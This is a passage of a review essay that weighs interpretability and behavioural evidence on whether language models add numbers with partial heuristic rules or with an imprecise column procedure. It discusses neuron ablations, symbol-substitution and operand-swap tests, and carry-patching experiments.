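*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* makes the most detailed case for partial rules. It examined Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J on the four basic operations, with operands from 0 to 300. Every operand and answer was a single token, so the models never had to pass a carry from one token to the next. Both Llama models got 97% of the additions right, while Pythia got 30% and GPT-J got 23%.

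Using activation patching, the researchers found that the parts of Llama 3 8B that matter for addition are six attention heads and the MLPs. When they replaced the output of everything else with its average, the network kept 97% of its performance, measured by how close the correct answer's score came to the highest score. They then searched for the neurons that mattered in the MLPs from layer 16 on, the first layer where a probe could read the answer. About 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to keep performance high, for a total of 3,200 per operation.

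An MLP neuron adds a fixed vector v_n to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation h_n. If u_r is the vector the model uses to score answer r, and we ignore the final rescaling, the neurons together contribute

score(r) = Σ h_n (v_n · u_r)

to that answer. Each neuron therefore casts something like a vote for many answers at once. One late neuron in Llama 3 8B was active when a sum was between about 240 and 270, and it raised the scores of numbers such as 254 and 255. Another responded to operands that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5.

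Neurons that each raise the scores of many possible answers could together produce an exact one. For 147 + 255, suppose one neuron raises the scores of answers from 390 to 420, another raises the scores of answers that end in 2, and a third raises the scores of answers with a 0 in the tens place. Many numbers are raised by one or two of these neurons, but only 402 is raised by all three.

The researchers classified the neurons using several types of rule: a number falls in a certain range, leaves a certain remainder or matches a pattern of digits, or the two operands are equal. For a rule that k problems fit, they took the k problems on which a neuron was most active and counted a match if at least 60% of them fit the rule. For neurons that promote answers directly, they also considered how strongly the neuron promoted the right answer. By this test, 91% of the 3,200 neurons matched at least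 one rule.

A 60% threshold is strict for narrow rules but loose for broad ones, such as "the first operand is even." Half of all problems fit that rule, so about 50% of the problems on a randomly activating neuron's list would fit it by chance.

The researchers then tested whether the rules matter by switching neurons off. Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on problems that fit the rule by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and lowered accuracy on other problems by less. In another test, they worked out which rules should apply to an individual problem and removed the neurons that best fitted those rules. This lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons from rules that didn't apply. In Pythia, removing 25 of the best-fitting neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

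The study also looked for the cause of wrong answers by comparing 50 problems that Llama 3 8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had more matching neurons on average, so missing rules were not the cause. But those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support, and the researchers concluded that models fail when this support is too weak. The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The difference was small, and the measure left out support for competing answers, which matters because a model errs only when a wrong answer scores higher than the right one.

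These neurons seem to develop gradually during training. In Pythia checkpoints from step 23,000 to step 143,000, more and more of the neurons found in the final model appeared, and at each checkpoint they accounted for 79% of the heuristics' contribution on average. The researchers found no sign of a different method that the heuristics later replaced.

### Heuristic neurons and structured computation

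These results show that many specialized neurons produce the answer together, but they don't rule out an algorithm. Many of the rules describe which results a neuron responds to, without explaining how the network computed them. For example, a neuron that responds when the tens digit of a sum is 6 depends on both the tens column and the carry into it, so either this neuron or another part of the network must combine them. A column adder made of neurons would also have parts that respond only to certain digits, and removing those parts would also damage only certain sums.

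A more informative test would check whether the same neurons do the same job for every column, including with rare combinations of digits. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* couldn't test this on long numbers because the answers it studied were single tokens. It also acknowledges that people chose its categories of rules, and that models with single-digit tokens might work differently.

There is good evidence that models have internal structure for addition. Yan found that probes can read column sums and carries inside Llama 3 8B, and probes can also read them inside Qwen3-4B. The strongest example is a set of attention heads that Wang and colleagues found in Mistral, whose attention moved one column to the right with each new digit of the answer. A general procedure must reuse the same part for each column, as these heads did, but they worked regularly only for short carry chains.

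Single-digit tokens don't guarantee that a model learns a general method, however. Gemma 2 2B writes numbers one digit at a time. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) compared Gemma's internal method across operand lengths of up to nine digits and concluded that the model had not learned general rules.

### Testing the rules of addition from outside

*Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?* instead tests whether the written answers have properties that a general procedure should guarantee. The researchers generated 100,000 sums with operands of up to 20 digits. They replaced the digits with other symbols, swapped the operands, and compared accuracy across lengths.

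Replacing the digits had the largest effect. In one version, for example, u stood for 0 and c for 9.

| Model | Ordinary digits | Other symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.8% | 7.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.9% | 16.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 96.1% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 94.9% | 14.2% |
| GPT-4o | 93.4% | 9.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.3% | 0.6% |

The study's test, which replaces digits with symbols, shows that a model's method depends on the usual digits. It doesn't establish the study's conclusion that models match patterns instead of applying rules, because a pocket calculator has an exact algorithm and can't add letters either. A model also has to translate the symbols before it can add them, and its tokenizer may merge several letters into one token. In the study, Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.57% on mapping the symbols and 0.58% on whole symbolic sums, which suggests that it usually failed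 before it reached the addition. In a separate comparison, the same model got 29% of symbolic sums with one to three digits right.

Models trained to reason in text were much better at transferring the steps to symbols. A judge model marked the column additions of Llama 3.3 70B correct in 73.8% of replies with ordinary digits and 0.8% with symbols. For a Llama 70B model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek R1, the figures were 68.9% and 42.9%. A similar model based on Qwen 7B scored 33% on column additions with symbols but got only 7% of the whole answers right. That looks more like a procedure with frequent slips than a missing procedure.

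### Swapping the operands

A general addition procedure should treat A + B and B + A alike. The study tested 50,000 pairs of numbers in both orders, sampling ten answers to each sum with some randomness. The table shows how many pairs a model got right in one order but not the other, with separate counts for at least five of the ten attempts and for all ten.

| Model | At least 5 attempts | All 10 attempts |
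|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3,232 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4,546 | 253 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5,086 | 1,771 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3,961 | 151 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 812 | 25 |

The study's headline figure, violations in about 20% of pairs, comes from small models without random sampling. It is weak evidence about how they add, because any model that makes many mistakes will often get only one of the two orders right. Llama 3.1 8B was right on about 43% of sums. If its errors in the two orders were unrelated, it would get exactly one order right in 2 × 0.43 × 0.57 = 49% of pairs, but the observed figure was 27%. This comparison is rough, since some sums are much harder than others, but it doesn't show more violations than unrelated errors would produce.

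The pairs that differed on all ten attempts are better evidence. If the order made no difference to the chance of success, the probability of ten right answers in one order and ten wrong ones in the other would be at most

2 × (1/2)^20 ≈ 0.000002

which is about 0.1 pairs in 50,000. Llama 3.3 70B had 1,771, so the order of the operands must affect its answers systematically. Separate rules for the first and second operand would explain this. So would a general procedure whose errors depend on where the digits are in the text. The misalignments that Bie and colleagues found, in which the model shifts one of the operands, could be errors of that kind. The result therefore counts against noise that is random on each attempt, but not against a regular imprecision.

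### Length, instructions and fine-tuning

In many models, accuracy fell for operands of four to six digits and rose again for eight to ten. The study takes this as a sign that the models use separate rules for different lengths. That is plausible, but Bie and colleagues suggest that tokenization may explain why misalignment changes regularly with length, and a model could have that problem while using the same procedure at every length.

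The detailed figures for Qwen2.5 7B, which reads numbers one digit at a time, show a plateau more than a rebound. Its accuracy was 79.2% at nine digits and 79.0% at thirteen, then fell to 51.5% at nineteen and rose to 57.7% at twenty. The test's design may have caused this last rise, because operands had to be below 2^64 (about 1.8 × 10^19). Every 20-digit operand therefore began with 1, and no sum of two such operands exceeded 20 digits.

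Explaining the rules in the prompt didn't help much either. *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?* reports that it lowered performance by 29.49%, but that figure is an average over three prompts for one model, Qwen2.5 7B. Two of the three prompts barely changed Llama 3 8B's score for carrying.

Fine-tuning results further support the partial-rules account. Training Qwen2.5 7B on ordinary sums raised its accuracy on them from 83.0% to 97.2%, but its accuracy on symbolic sums fell from 0.6% to zero. Training it on symbolic sums raised its accuracy on those to 30.7% but reduced its accuracy on ordinary sums to zero. The model improved only on the kind of sum it was trained on, as the account predicts. However, a model with a sound procedure for digits would show much the same result if it had never learned to apply that procedure to other symbols.

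### Carries in written-out sums

When a model writes out its steps, researchers can see whether it states the right carries and test whether it uses them. Dalton did this with three training stages of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, using sums of two, four and six digits. The first stage was trained on example answers, the second also on preferences between answers, and the finished model also on rewards for correct answers. Writing out steps raised the finished model's accuracy from 86.9% to 93.1% on problems where it completed its reply both with and without them. The two earlier stages showed no significant gain.

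The model can't simply have memorized the answers during these stages. A search of the training data from these stages found 76 of the 98 different two-digit sums in the main test, but only one of the four-digit sums, 9999 + 1, and none of the six-digit sums. The finished model still got 72.8% of the six-digit sums right when it completed its reply. The search didn't cover the earlier pretraining data.

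Limited reach doesn't fit the pattern of errors well. Sums in which a carry passed through every column were the easiest for all three stages, with 96.8 to 100% correct. Sums whose digits suggested carries but didn't form a long chain were the hardest, with 65.6 to 73.8% correct. These figures combine answers with and without written steps, and long chains built for a test may look unusually regular, as 9999 + 1 does.

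Dalton's attempts to change a carry inside the model mostly failed. The patching experiment replaced the vectors of the eight tokens just before the model calculated the digit that should have changed. The other digits stayed the same in 92.2% of cases, but the model preferred the digit that fitted the new carry in only 42.2%. The method that learned which part of the vector to swap also rarely worked, even though that part covered about half of the vector's dimensions.

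One possible explanation is that the written text contained the carry in more than one place, so the model could recover it after an internal swap. Blocking the model's attention to the statement in which it used a carry did little more damage than blocking a random statement. When Dalton also blocked the statement just before it, where the model had worked out the carry, the finished model changed the digit more often than it did with two random statements blocked. Blocking both statements also disturbed other digits, so the effect may not come from the carry alone.

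The final answer also depends heavily on what the model has written. Dalton took ten wrong solutions from the first stage, all for sums that the model could do without written steps. Given these solutions, the first stage repeated the wrong answer all ten times and the finished model seven times. Both stages were at least 98% accurate on a set of two- and four-digit sums without any steps, but only about 20% accurate when they had to answer two thirds of the way through a solution.

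These experiments don't isolate a simple carry variable, such as a single direction that represents "carry 1". Dalton notes that the carry may be spread over several positions or layers, or encoded nonlinearly, and that the interventions may have targeted the wrong place. The failures are evidence against the simplest version of a column algorithm, but they don't show that the model has no procedure.

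### What a network can hold, learn and execute

The dispute is partly about whether a transformer can represent an addition procedure, whether it learns one in training, and whether it executes that procedure reliably. A transformer may be able to represent a procedure that it doesn't learn in training, or it may learn one that it executes unreliably.

Language models' architecture doesn't prevent them from adding moderately long numbers. In Rivadeneira Quintero's experiment, small Qwen models with hand-built circuits added far longer numbers than unmodified models with the same architecture could.

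Training can also produce an exact method, at least in small models trained only on addition. The model that Quirke and Barez examined in *Understanding Addition in Transformers* does ordinary column addition, split into parts that it can compute in parallel, with separate steps for digit sums, carries and sums of 9.

Wen and colleagues compared two versions of a later addition model by Quirke and colleagues, one from before training converged and one from after. Like the language models, the under-trained version made most of its errors when the carry potential was close to a whole number. On a two-dimensional map of its vectors, paths connected the clusters for neighbouring digits. The clusters were more isolated in the fully trained version. Wen and colleagues conclude that training sharpens the boundaries between carries, so these errors fade. They infer this from the map, because they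 show the error curve only for the under-trained version.

If they are right, a model can go through a stage of carrying unreliably before it learns an exact procedure. Language models may stop at that stage because general text contains few long sums. But more practice doesn't always lead to a general method. The Gemma 2 2B model that Wang and colleagues trained on carry chains still failed on chains longer than those in its training.

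The evidence for partial rules and for a noisy procedure also comes from different tasks. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* studied short sums that models answer in one token, while Wen and colleagues studied ten-digit sums in models that write one digit at a time. Researchers could test both explanations on the same task by classifying the neurons of Qwen3-4B as it writes a long sum. If the same neurons estimated the carry at every column, and their estimates were worst near whole numbers, the model would be running one procedure imprecisely. Partial rules would be the better description if different neurons handled different columns or digits.
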